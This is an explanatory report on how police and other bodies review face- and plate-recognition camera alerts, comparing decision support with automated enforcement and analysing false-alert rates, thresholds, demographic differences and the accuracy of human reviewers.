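# Human review of people flagged by recognition cameras: decision support versus automated enforcement

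## What happens between a camera's match and action against a person?

Recognition cameras are cameras linked to software that compares faces or vehicle number plates with a stored set. Police forces use them to find people with outstanding warrants, shops to spot customers they have barred, border agencies to check travellers, and traffic authorities to fine drivers. The software reports a match when a captured face or plate is similar enough to a stored one. A match does not prove identity, but it can lead to a stop, a refusal or a fine in two broad ways. In decision support, a person uses the match to decide whether to act, while in automated enforcement the match triggers the action directly.

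British police use face recognition as decision support. Live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales during 2024, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and 13 of the 43 forces there were using them by March 2026. The forces follow written procedures that describe what happens between a camera alert and a police stop.

### From the camera to the stop

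Suppose a man walks through a railway station where police are using live recognition, which compares people with a watchlist as they pass the camera. The watchlist is the stored set of faces (or, in other systems, number plates) that the system looks for. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) gives the typical size as several hundred to a few thousand entries.

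Before the system can make a match, the camera must capture a usable image of the face, which it can do only within a small area. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic-science standards body, gives a typical requirement of 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. At 80 pixels, a two-megapixel camera covers a strip about one and a half metres wide. If a person looks down at their phone or walks close behind someone taller, the camera may never capture a usable image of their face.

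The software finds the face in the video frame and converts it into a template, which is a numerical description of the features. It then compares this template with those made from the watchlist images. Each algorithm has its own template format, so a police force that changes its algorithm has to regenerate every watchlist template from the original images.

An algorithm compares the man's template with each one on the watchlist and produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two images are. Police systems commonly express this score as a number between 0 and 1, so it can be mistaken for a probability, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% probability that the two images show the same person. That probability also depends on the algorithm, the quality of the images and how many people on the watchlist walk past the camera.

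The threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a match, and people choose it. POST gives 0.6 as the value in some police systems. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at UK ports, require a threshold above 0.64. The choice trades one kind of error for another, and two rates describe the trade:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are on the list that return the right match. If ten listed people walk past and the system correctly flags nine, the rate is 90%.
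- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that nevertheless return a match. If the system flags one such person in every thousand, the rate is 0.1%.

Lowering the match threshold tends to raise both the true recognition rate and the false alert rate. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, warns forces against concentrating on the true recognition rate, because staff may get more false alerts than they can manage. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how many staff are available to review alerts.

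If the man's best score falls below the threshold, the software should delete his image and template at once, and no one reviews them. If the score is above the threshold, the system sends an alert. OSAC recommends that the alert show the face from the video beside the watchlist image, with the stored information about the listed person. It also recommends including the full video frame, with bystanders' faces obscured, to help staff find the man in the crowd.

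A system can send the alert on the first frame that clears the match threshold, or keep tracking the person in case a later frame scores higher. Waiting should give the reviewer a better picture, but the person keeps moving in the meantime. OSAC describes a third option, sending a short video clip, which gives the reviewer more material for comparison but may take longer to review.

In the College of Policing's guidance, an operator compares the images and accepts or rejects the match before anyone acts on it. The operator passes an accepted match to an engagement officer, who makes the final decision on whether to approach the person. However, the College's *Terminology* (2022) assigns the assessment of the alert, which it calls adjudication, to the engagement officer, with the operator supporting as needed, so the officer is also a second reviewer. Both are supposed to consider what might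 have caused the software to make a mistake, such as a head covering, glare or rain.

The arrangement varies by force. British Transport Police allow either the operator or the engagement officer to review the alert. At ports, the Home Office uses a longer chain. A police officer reviews the image, then an immigration officer reviews it again and sends a description of the passenger to a colleague, who makes the approach. The Home Office also requires engagement officers to be satisfied that there is a match before approaching anyone. That requirement is slightly at odds with a chain in which the last officer may be working from a description.

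Neither body lets an alert lead automatically to a stop, but British Transport Police say they generally expect officers to engage with the person if the review and a risk assessment support it.

After an alert, an officer still has to find the person. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reports a 2022 deployment in London that produced four alerts and three stops; in the fourth case, staff could not locate the person in the crowd. If the officer does find the person, the officer asks questions and checks documents. The College of Policing classifies an alert as "confirmed true" or "confirmed false" after an engagement, and as "false" when the operator rejects the match and nobody approaches the person. OSAC adds "unconfirmed" for cases in which the reviewer accepted the match but nobody established who the person was.

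These categories cannot separate reviewer errors from software errors if deployment logs are the only evidence. When a person walks away after a rejected alert, nobody learns their true identity. If the reviewer wrongly dismissed a correct match, the log therefore records a false alert by the software.

### Different kinds of match

The man in the station went through identification, or one-to-many comparison, in which the software checks whether a face belongs to anyone on a list. A passport e-gate does verification, or one-to-one comparison, in which the software compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport they present.

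Searching a list is more likely to produce a false match than verifying one person's identity, because a search makes more comparisons. If each comparison has an independent chance *p* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match against a list of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *p* when that product is small. With a *p* of one in a million, a verification produces a false match once in a million attempts, and a search against 10,000 people does so about once in a hundred. Real comparisons are not fully independent, so this is only a rough guide. The College of Policing considers the number of passers-by a larger influence on the count of false alerts than the size of the list.

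An honest traveller has trouble when an e-gate fails to find a match, whereas a passer-by has trouble when a camera finds one.

Forms of identification differ in how long people have to think and in what a match is supposed to show. Live recognition allows the least time because the person is leaving. A live match suggests that someone who has just passed the camera is a particular person on the watchlist.

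An investigative search, which British police call retrospective facial recognition, compares an image from a past event with a database to suggest who is shown. It returns a ranked list of similar faces, called a candidate list. The database can be very large. POST counts over 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a trained operator who assesses the results and an investigating officer who then reviews any confirmed match alongside the other evidence. Both can in principle take hours or days, since they don't have to decide before the person walks away. But the match is a weaker claim, because the top entry is the most similar face that the software found, and the person in the footage may not be in the database at all.

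A scan started by an officer falls between the two. The officer photographs someone with a phone and searches at once, usually because the person cannot or will not give a name. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance treats this as fundamentally different from live recognition because a human operator chose to submit that image. The person is also present, so the officer can question them. Since the encounter has already begun, the match affects what the officer does next rather than whether to approach. South Wales and Gwent police use such scans, and the Metropolitan Police have announced a six-month trial with a small number of trained users.

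Number-plate software turns the picture of a plate into letters and digits and looks these up in a list. A correct read shows that a plate with that registration passed the camera, but not who was driving or whether the plate was on the right vehicle, since people copy plates. A patrol that wants to intercept the car has minutes at most to check the read, while an authority that sends fines by post has days. Checking a plate is also easier for a person than checking a face. Most people can read a plate in a clear photograph, whereas OSAC treats the comparison of unfamiliar faces as a task for selected and trained staff.

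### Four ways to divide the decision

Any of these matches can feed a design that gives people more or less of the decision. Four designs cover most of the ground.

| Design | Everyday illustration | Nearest level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises and a person decides | A station camera flags a possible wanted man, and an officer decides whether to stop him | 4 |
| The system acts unless a person stops it | A shop door locks fifteen seconds after a match with a barred customer, unless a guard cancels | 6 |
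| The system acts and a person reviews on appeal | A bus-lane camera reads a plate and a fine goes out; an official checks the photograph if the driver objects | 7 or 8 |
| The system acts alone | An unstaffed car-park barrier stays down for any plate on a barred list | 10 |

The levels come from engineering research on how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 3 it narrows the options to a few, which is roughly what a candidate list does, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the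 person. A fine with a right of appeal is arguably nearer to level 8 than to level 7, because no official looks at the case until the driver appeals.

The more useful part of the model may be that Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A police deployment is highly automated in the first two and hardly at all in the last. *Police use of facial recognition* states that the technology "is not automated decision making", which is a fair description of the decision to stop someone. But the software has already selected the few passers-by a reviewer will see, using a threshold that people chose in advance.

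Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than he expected. A level describes only what the operator is permitted to do, not whether the operator has the time, pictures or inclination to do it. The guard in the shop has a formal veto, but it may be of little use when the guard has only fifteen seconds and another customer to serve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself, can weaken decision support in a similar way. If a reviewer accepts every alert unread, a level 4 system becomes, without any change to its software, close to automated enforcement.

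### Three questions for the person who decides

A person who reviews a match may have to judge whether the faces belong to the same person, whether the list entry is correct, and whether action is justified. Comparing the faces can settle only the first question.

Even if the reviewer is right that the man in the station is the person in the watchlist photograph, the watchlist entry may still be wrong. Someone may have filed the photograph under another man's name, or a court may have withdrawn the warrant that morning. The reviewer could not detect either mistake from the two images, so the review largely depends on checks made before the cameras go on. The Home Office requires staff to take all reasonable steps to ensure that each image is of the intended person, and they may not load the watchlist more than 24 hours before a deployment starts. The authorising officer must also be satisfied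 that everyone on it still belongs there.

Whether action is justified depends on the law and the circumstances. A man listed because a court order restricts where he may go has not necessarily broken that order by walking through a station. British Transport Police state that an alert alone does not justify arrest, search or detention. They want further checks first, or as soon as possible afterwards if the officer has to act at once. At ports, an immigration officer who approaches someone has to establish that person's identity, nationality and lawful status before deciding what action to take, if any.

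The gap between a match and action is widest in an investigative search. Even a correct match shows only who appears in the footage. After a theft from a shop, for example, a person recorded near the till may have been buying something. An investigator needs corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the theft and does not depend on the match. A second reviewer who looks at the same two photographs and agrees does not provide corroboration.

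## How often do the systems flag the wrong person?

Police forces usually report errors as a share of the faces their cameras scan. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announces the force's annual report on live recognition, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% of faces scanned, or about one in 315,000. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and sent 2,077 alerts, 10 of which (about 0.5%) were false.

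### Errors per face and errors per alert

People who aren't on any list can use the false-alert rate per face to judge how likely the cameras are to flag them. Reviewers see only the alerts, so they need the rate per alert to decide how far to trust the next one.

In a pilot at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's note of a report in the newspaper Metro. The pilot's rate of false alerts per face scanned was very low, almost identical to the Metropolitan Police's, even though 100% of its alerts were false.

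Three other sets of counts help fill in the range. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the final results of a trial that ended in October 2026. Jennings, a superintendent at Essex Police, gives the force's totals in *Equality impact assessment* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each London deployment separately. The 2026 line below adds up its rows for January to August, a few of which contain figures that contradict each other.

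| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 315,000 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to August 2026 | about 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | 310,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 153,000 | 3.1% |
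| Essex, to February 2026 | 2,586,230 | about 350 | 4 | 647,000 | 1.1% |
| British Transport Police pilot, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 330,000 | 100% |

Essex has the lowest rate of false alerts per face in the table, but the share of its alerts that were false is about double London's. The London cameras found someone on the watchlist about once in every 1,500 faces and the Essex cameras about once in every 7,400, so London had more correct alerts for each false one.

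Most of these rates are based on very few errors. A single false alert in 330,000 faces is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 59,000 and one in 13 million. In Western Australia, the share of alerts that were incorrect fell during the trial. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* (2026), an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, cites an interim count of eight incorrect alerts out of 209, or 3.8%. The last 83 alerts added only one more error.

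South East Londoner, a local news site, calculates from deployment records that the share of the London force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software probably explains much of that fall, but changes in who is on the list or where the cameras stand could also have contributed.

### Why the crowd matters as much as the software

Three quantities determine the share of alerts that are correct. Let *p* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *T* the true positive identification rate and *F* the false positive identification rate. Listed people then produce correct alerts at a rate of *pT* per passer-by, and everyone else produces false alerts at a rate of (1 − *p*)*F*. The share of alerts that are correct is

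*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives values of *T* and *F* for the Corsight algorithm that Essex uses. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reused footage from 2022 in which 401 recruited participants, mostly actors and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among ordinary crowds, most of them about ten times. It ran the footage against about 180,000 custody photographs. It added the participants' own photographs to the list to count how often the software found them, and left those photographs out to count false matches, since any match to a participant would then be wrong.

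At a threshold of 55, on a scale that runs to 100, the system correctly flagged 89% of listed people (*T*). For a list of 18,000 images, the laboratory gives the rate at which unlisted people are wrongly flagged (*F*) as one in 5,700. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and 20 of them are on the list. On average, the system correctly flags 17.8 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 17.5 of the other 99,980, so only about half of its alerts are correct. If just two listed people pass, the same software flags 1.8 of them on average and still produces about 17.5 false alerts, so the correct share drops to 9%.

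The laboratory also gives a rate for a list of 1,800 images, where *F* falls to one in 57,000.

| Watchlist | 20 listed people among 100,000 | 2 listed people among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 images | 50% of alerts correct | 9% of alerts correct |
| 1,800 images | 91% of alerts correct | 50% of alerts correct |

A list ten times as long produces ten times as many false alerts. If ten times as many listed people also pass the camera, the share of alerts that are correct stays the same, as in the two cells that show 50%. Each added name raises the number of false alerts, but it raises the number of correct alerts only if that person is likely to pass the camera. A list of people wanted in the town where the cameras stand should therefore produce a higher share of correct alerts than an equally long list drawn from the whole country.

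This is probably what happened at the stations. The British Transport Police page on the pilot notes that the railway has a "transient population", and the force's lists have at most a few thousand entries, compared with 17,000 or more in London. The Metropolitan Police had a similar result in a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, with one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. But the Croydon pilot also led to frequent arrests, according to the force's announcement, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

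The formula also shows that a system can meet a limit on errors per face even when most of its alerts are wrong. The College of Policing's guidance suggests keeping false alerts at or below one per 1,000 people in most deployments. At that rate, the London cameras would have produced about 3,150 false alerts in the year to September 2025, alongside 2,067 correct ones, so six in ten alerts would have been wrong.

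### Threshold, list size and image quality

Raising the threshold removes false alerts faster than correct ones, at least over the range the National Physical Laboratory tested. Each 3.5-point increase roughly halved the false positive identification rate.

| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate, 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 |
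| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83% | no false alerts seen |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cuts false alerts by about 96%, but increases the share of listed people the system misses from 6% to 13%. Whether that is a good trade depends on whom the police are looking for. A force might reasonably accept more false alerts to find a missing child than to find someone who failed to pay a fine.

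Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised the force against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more listed people but add 0.23% to the false alarms, which he thought not necessarily worthwhile. That 0.23% can only refer to the 180,000-image list, since with 18,000 images the false positive identification rate is about 0.05% in total, even at threshold 50. Essex's lists are nearer 2,000. On a list of 1,800, the change would add about two false alerts per 100,000 faces and, if 20 listed people pass, about a third of one correct alert. The advice still looks sound, but by a much smaller margin than the percentages imply.

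The laboratory scaled down its results from 180,000 images instead of running the software against the shorter lists. It relied on false matches being nearly proportional to list size, as described earlier, and assumed that the true positive identification rate stays the same. Both assumptions are reasonable while false matches are rare.

Thresholds for different algorithms are not comparable. A score of 0.64 on the Metropolitan Police's system, which uses software from Japan's NEC, has no fixed relation to 64 on Corsight's. According to Computer Weekly, the National Physical Laboratory's original study of NEC's algorithm (2023) found one false match in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 images at a threshold of 0.6. London's lists are nearly twice as long, so at that rate the 2026 deployments would have produced well over a thousand false alerts instead of 13. The force's higher threshold of 0.64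 may explain most of the difference. People also confuse tests of different algorithms. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* traced one accuracy figure cited in connection with Essex to the test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use.

Image quality affects both kinds of error. In the laboratory's footage, at threshold 55, the system found 93% of participants at Piccadilly Circus on one July day and 84% in Oxford Street on another. That gap was statistically significant and slightly larger than any gap between demographic groups, although the mix of participants also varied from day to day. All the days were bright, and several participants wore sunhats and sunglasses. Poor images can also create false alerts. Essex Police attribute all four of their false alerts to low-quality pictures entering the system "rather than failures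 of the live matching process itself". The distinction is useful to engineers, but an alert based on a picture too poor to compare is still an error by the system.

The 89% figure is probably close to a best case. The laboratory used photographs taken on the same day as the walks, in good light and with participants facing the camera, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Participants were also told not to look down at their phones. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that when Cambridge University researchers tested the same software at the same threshold, it recognised just over half of the people on the list. With *T* at 50% and *F* still at one in 5,700, the share of correct alerts in the 20-person example falls from 50% to 36%, and the system misses ten of the 20 people instead of two.

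Ordinary deployments don't show how many listed people the system misses, because nobody knows which of them walked past unnoticed. According to the College of Policing, the only way to measure the true positive identification rate is to put known people, such as police staff, on a test list and send them through the crowd.

### Differences between ethnic groups

In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the Corsight algorithm's false positive identification rate at low thresholds was far higher for Black participants than for White ones. These results are for the full 180,000-image list, which contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces.

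| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.27% | 6.98% | 0.30% | 10.24% |
| 45 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.00% | 0.83% |

The differences are statistically significant at 50 and below. At 55 they are not, and the laboratory calls the algorithm equitable there, but only seven false alerts remained, from three people. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, presumably because somebody in the 180,000 photographs looked very much like her. Three people are too few to reveal even a large difference between groups, so the result at 55 is weak evidence of equal treatment.

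The laboratory's definition of "equitable" allows a statistically significant difference if the consequences are negligible in practice, with the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000 as the test. At threshold 50 with 1,800 images, the rate for Black women is about one in 3,700, so the system passes. With 18,000 images, their rate is about one in 375 and the system fails. A force that checked only the average for all participants would miss this failure, because the average with 18,000 images is one in 1,900, which is within the limit.

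Essex Police say the two studies found no evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. That is true at the threshold the force uses, subject to the reservation about numbers, but not at the lower thresholds in the same laboratory report.

Correct matches also varied, but in a different direction. At threshold 55 the system found 94% of the Black men on the list and 86% of the White men. The laboratory could not rule out chance, while the Cambridge researchers judged a similar gap in their own test to be significant. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions that the developers may have caused the gap by training the algorithm too heavily on Black faces. This kind of gap does no direct harm to people who are not on the list, but it gives a wanted White man a better chance than a wanted Black man of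 walking past undetected.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were Black. If every passer-by were equally likely to be falsely flagged, that share would have to be about half for there to be even a 5% chance of eight or more out of ten. The cameras are not placed at random, so the share may be well above the city's average, but half would be high. The watchlist could also contribute. If it contains many Black faces, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it, even if the algorithm works equally well for all groups.

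### Searches of the police database

Investigative searches use far longer lists. Each month, police forces run around 25,000 searches of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of another National Physical Laboratory test. A third company, Cognitec, supplies the database's search algorithm. At the setting the police use, it returned the right person in over 99% of test searches.

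That figure covers only searches for people who are in the database. For anyone else, every match the software returns is wrong. The formula also applies here, with *p* as the share of searches whose subject is in the database. Nobody knows that share in advance, and it presumably varies with the crime.

The Home Office is much less specific about errors by ethnic group. It states that the algorithm is "more likely to incorrectly include some demographic groups" in a limited set of circumstances. The summary does not include the groups, the rates or the threshold. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces had used the old one.

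Buyers of these systems often rely on tests by NIST, the US standards institute, which regularly compares many companies' algorithms on very large sets of images. The College of Policing calls NIST's results a good starting point and tells forces to measure their own algorithm on realistic data as well. In the Essex case, Jennings records that Corsight supplied results from July 2022 in which its software had one of the smallest differences between demographic groups of any algorithm tested. These were differences in the false match rate, which is how often the software wrongly treats images of two different people as the same person. When the laboratory later tested the software on street footage with a long list, rates for Black women at threshold 40 were more than forty times those for White women. The software version may have changed in between, but a small gap in comparisons between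 pairs of images does not guarantee a small gap in the street.

### How forces count false alerts

Laboratory testers know who everyone is, but deployment logs depend on the reviewer's judgment. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a match, the log can record a false alert by the software. When a reviewer accepts a false match and the person is then lost in the crowd, the log records a correct alert, which lowers the count of false alerts.

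Metropolitan Police records from January to August 2026 contain 37 alerts marked as true but unconfirmed, almost three times the number of false alerts. If all 37 were false, the false share of alerts would rise from 0.5% to 2.1%. Most of them were probably correct, given how the confirmed alerts turned out, so the real figure should be near the lower end of that range.

Another column lists all 13 false alerts as confirmed and none as unconfirmed. Under the College of Policing's definitions, officers can confirm a false alert only by engaging with the person flagged. If London follows those definitions, no reviewer dismissed a false match from the pictures alone in eight months and 2,372 alerts. In the previous year, four of the ten people falsely flagged were never stopped. Either reviewers no longer catch errors before officers approach someone, or staff are using the column differently.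 It is unclear from the totals which is true, and therefore what the records show about human review.

The same difficulty affects the most striking claim from Essex. The force resumed deployments in April 2026 after a pause, and Corsight announced that 353,000 scans had produced 173 alerts and no false matches. At the laboratory's headline rate of one in 5,700, that many scans should have produced about 62 false matches.

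Most of the gap comes from the size of the watchlist. The threshold does not contribute, because Essex uses 55, the same setting as the headline figure. The deployments on the Essex Police website used watchlists of between 1,872 and 2,645 images. The test rate for lists of about that size is close to one in 57,000, which would give about six false alerts. If false alerts occurred independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 500.

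A lucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the earlier record makes it less likely still. In its first 76 deployments, Essex recorded four false alerts over 2.6 million faces, while the laboratory test rate predicts about 45. At the rate of those deployments, zero is the most likely result for 353,000 faces.

Several things could explain the remaining difference. Essex and its supplier recalibrated the system to reject poor images, and the supplier has since changed the algorithm. The crowds and lists in Essex may contain fewer people from the groups in which the laboratory found its false matches. The laboratory's estimate is also imprecise because it depends heavily on one woman with a lookalike. Finally, the cameras in Essex may count a person twice if that person turns away and back, which would make the error rate per face look lower, whereas the laboratory merged such repeats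 before calculating its rates.

The way alerts are counted could also explain the difference between the field and laboratory rates. Of the 173 alerts, 30 led to no intervention. In the individual deployments that Essex has published, every alert counts as positive, including those that nobody followed up. If six of the 30 were false, the field rate would match the laboratory's. One deployment also shows no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention. Officers may have stopped someone other than the person flagged. If they stopped the person flagged and the software was wrong, the alert was false by the force's own definition, and the total number of false alerts is not zero.

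Essex's published figures also contain plainer mistakes. The website gives 108,000 faces for 76 deployments, while Jennings gives 2,586,230 for the same deployments. The smaller number must be wrong, since Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) had already reported 383,356 faces in the first 38 deployments. The website also equates a false alert risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The two figures come from the laboratory's results for lists of 180,000 and 1,800 images.

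Finding no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For Essex's 353,000 faces, that is one in 118,000. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police described their system as "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, but a system in which one alert in twenty is false could also produce 61 correct alerts. At the port of Holyhead, three deployments listed in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) had no incorrect alerts among 3,571 faces, which is barely enough to show that the system met the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000.

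## Can a human reviewer catch a false match?

Police records are a poor guide to how many false matches reviewers catch, so psychologists run experiments with volunteers. The volunteers judge whether pairs of photographs show the same person, and the psychologists check their answers against the subjects' true identities. In some experiments, the volunteers also see a face recognition system's decision.

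### When reviewers see only the faces

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on the kind of mistake current software makes. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave nearly nine million comparisons. For each algorithm, they picked nine pairs of different people with high similarity scores and three pairs showing the same person. Then 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison each judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm. They had no time limit and were not told the algorithm's result.

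The pairs of different people came from three bands of similarity score. The loosest band held pairs that would pass a software threshold allowing one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not a threshold allowing only one in 10,000. The strictest band ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Volunteers wrongly judged 8.5% of the pairs in the loosest band to be the same person, and 21% in the strictest.

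Even in the strictest band, untrained volunteers caught about four in five false matches, but they recognised only 67% of the true ones. The researchers had chosen true pairs with low scores, so an ordinary set of true matches would probably be easier. The volunteers also saw three times as many false pairs as true ones, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

The paper states that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the highest threshold, but its own figures show a drop from 91.5% to 79%. The share of false matches that volunteers missed did more than double.

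Reviewers catch a smaller share of false matches at a strict threshold, probably because it removes the pairs a person could easily tell apart and leaves the close lookalikes. But far fewer false matches get past both the software and the reviewer. If the software compares a million pairs of different people with the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons, it reports about 1,000 false matches, and at the volunteers' rates a reviewer would accept about 88 of them. At one in 100,000, it reports about ten, and the reviewer would accept about two.

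Volunteers also accepted more false matches from some algorithms than from others. In the strictest band, the rate was about 17% for two of the four algorithms and 29% for the worst, judging by the published figures. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this difference when choosing software, but each algorithm supplied only three pairs per band, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could account for much of it.

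### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who rejects every match will catch every false one, so the catch rate alone does not measure skill. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell true matches from false ones, and the criterion is how alike two faces must look before that person answers "same".

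Both come from two percentages. Let *H* be the share of true matches that the reviewer accepts and *A* the share of false matches that the reviewer accepts. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, written *d′*, and the criterion, *c*, are then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)].

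A *d′* of zero means the reviewer is guessing. A reviewer with a positive *c* leans towards answering "different", and one with a negative *c* leans towards "same".

Two reviewers can be equally good at comparing faces, each with a sensitivity of 1.5, and still accept different shares of false matches. A reviewer with a criterion of zero accepts 77% of true matches and 23% of false ones. A more cautious reviewer, with a criterion of 0.5, accepts 60% of true matches and 11% of false ones. The cautious reviewer accepts about half as many false matches but also rejects 17 more of every 100 true matches.

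The results for the 801 volunteers look like this. The middle acceptance rate follows from the published sensitivity and criterion.

| Band | False match rate | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

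Edakoth and colleagues attribute the lower criterion in the strictest band to a change in the volunteers' bias, but the simpler explanation is that the pairs in that band looked more alike. A change in bias seems doubtful because the volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from. *H* is also calculated from the same true pairs for all three bands, so a rise in *A* automatically lowers both *d′* and *c*.

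### Experience, training and talent

People who check faces for a living are often no better at it than anyone else. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reviews earlier research in which error rates of 10–20% are common with good photographs, and rates above 30% are common when the pictures vary as they do in practice. In one study it cites, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, although individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%.

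*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites similar results for notaries and supermarket cashiers. However, German passport officers outperformed novices in one study. Officers with longer service did worse, so initial training may have helped them more than practice did.

Two groups are reliably better than most people at matching faces. Forensic facial examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature, and super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability. According to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), super-recognisers are better than the general population at telling whether two faces match, but in difficult tasks they also require more resemblance before they answer "same". They may therefore make fewer false identifications partly because of this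 stricter criterion.

Howard and colleagues note that an examiner may spend weeks or months on a case, whereas security staff may have only seconds or minutes. An examiner who has to decide before someone leaves a station cannot use the full method, so results from unhurried comparisons may overstate how well that examiner would do there.

Many people who use the technology have no such training. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a 2023 US government audit in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

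### Candidate lists

An investigative search is harder to review than a single pair of faces, because the software fills the candidate list with people who resemble the person in the picture. White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with commercial software that picked the eight most similar faces from a database of millions of images. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary, participants picked the right person from 45% of the lists that contained that person and rejected 45% of the lists that did not. Passport officers who used face recognition in their daily work made errors on more than half of the lists, as did students.

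Some of this difficulty comes from the number of candidates on a list. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts one lookalike in ten when judging them singly. If the judgments are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of eight lookalikes is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. Participants got a similar share wrong, 55%, when the right person was not on the list. The match is partly luck, because people compare candidates with each other and can choose only one. Longer lists should lead to more errors, and Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that they do, for both novices and professionals.

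Trained examiners do better here too, but Stewart and Kukucka put their average error rate on simulated searches at around 30%, with wide variation between individuals. They add that the test images were better than those in most criminal investigations, which are often blurred or badly lit, or show only part of a face.

### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's result from the volunteers to avoid influencing them, but a police reviewer always knows that result, because reviewers see only the pairs of faces that the software has reported as a match.

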